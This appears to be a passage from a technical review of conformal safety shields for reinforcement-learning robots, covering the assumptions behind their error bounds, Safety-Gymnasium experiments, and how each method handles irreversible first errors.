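With δ at 2% and ε̄ at 5%, the bound is 6.9%. If some action always passes, ε̄ is zero and the bound falls to 2%, but a 2% risk at each step would still make a breach almost certain within 200 independent steps. The theorem holds for ε̄ as high as 1, where the bound is 100%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing an ε̄ of zero would take complete knowledge of the dynamics.

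The proof assumes that the error limit holds with probability 1 − δ at each step. Adaptive conformal inference ensures only that the limit holds on about a fraction 1 − δ of steps in the long run. The assumption must also hold for the action the shield selects, but picking the actions with the best predicted scores favours those whose safety the model overestimates. Kwon and colleagues typically predict only one or two steps ahead because errors grow over longer predictions, so the shield can approve an action that makes a later collision unavoidable.

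The experiments used two simulated robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per method and 100 test episodes per policy. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7 during training. The test on unseen dynamics used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The experiments combined the shield with a training penalty that steers the policy away from actions with high predicted costs.

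On the unseen dynamics, combining the shield with the penalty gave a low violation rate and a high return on all four tasks, and the results were more consistent than with either alone. CPO and Saute, two of the six comparison methods, also had few violations but earned lower returns. The comparison methods had one advantage, which was that they received the true values of the hidden parameters, while the shielded policy had to infer them. The shield ran its full check at 7% to 29% of steps and increased the computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

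These results cover new values of parameters that already varied in the training data. If a robot loses a wheel, its motion might not match any combination of the fixed networks. The prediction errors should then widen the margin until few actions pass, and the shield falls back on the best rejected action.

### When the first error is irreversible

The methods need different information once the agent is in use.

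| Method | What it must observe in use |
|---|---|
| Conformal policy control | The outcomes of executed actions, if it is to calibrate a further policy update |
| Conformal policy learning | The new person's characteristics, but not the outcome |
| ACoFi | The critic's own value one step later |
| Cost-aware adaptive inference | The true state of the constraint and the severity of any violation |
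| Adaptive shielding | The next state and the positions of hazards |

Conformal policy control sets its limit before deployment, so the limit covers the first action as well as later ones. If a designer could apply it to whole episodes with a 1% limit, and its assumptions held, the designer could expect at most about one robot in 100 to break in its first episode. Adaptive conformal inference gives no such limit. Its bound describes an average over a long run, so all 100 robots could break at their first step, ending their runs, without contradicting it.

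An adaptive method can still prevent an irreversible breach if harmless prediction errors come first. On a floor that slowly gets wetter, a robot's foot may slide a centimetre further than predicted, then two. The method widens the safety margin after each error, perhaps enough to stop the robot before it falls. A robot approaching an unmarked drop has no small errors to learn from. Weighting errors by severity doesn't help in that case either, because the extra correction applies only after a violation.

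The starting margin then matters more than the update. Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adapted threshold from one task to the next when the same source of error affects both. A designer could let the margin adapt in a simulator or a padded test area, where a fall does little damage, and then start the real robot with the widest margin reached there. The real floor may still cause larger errors than those seen in testing.
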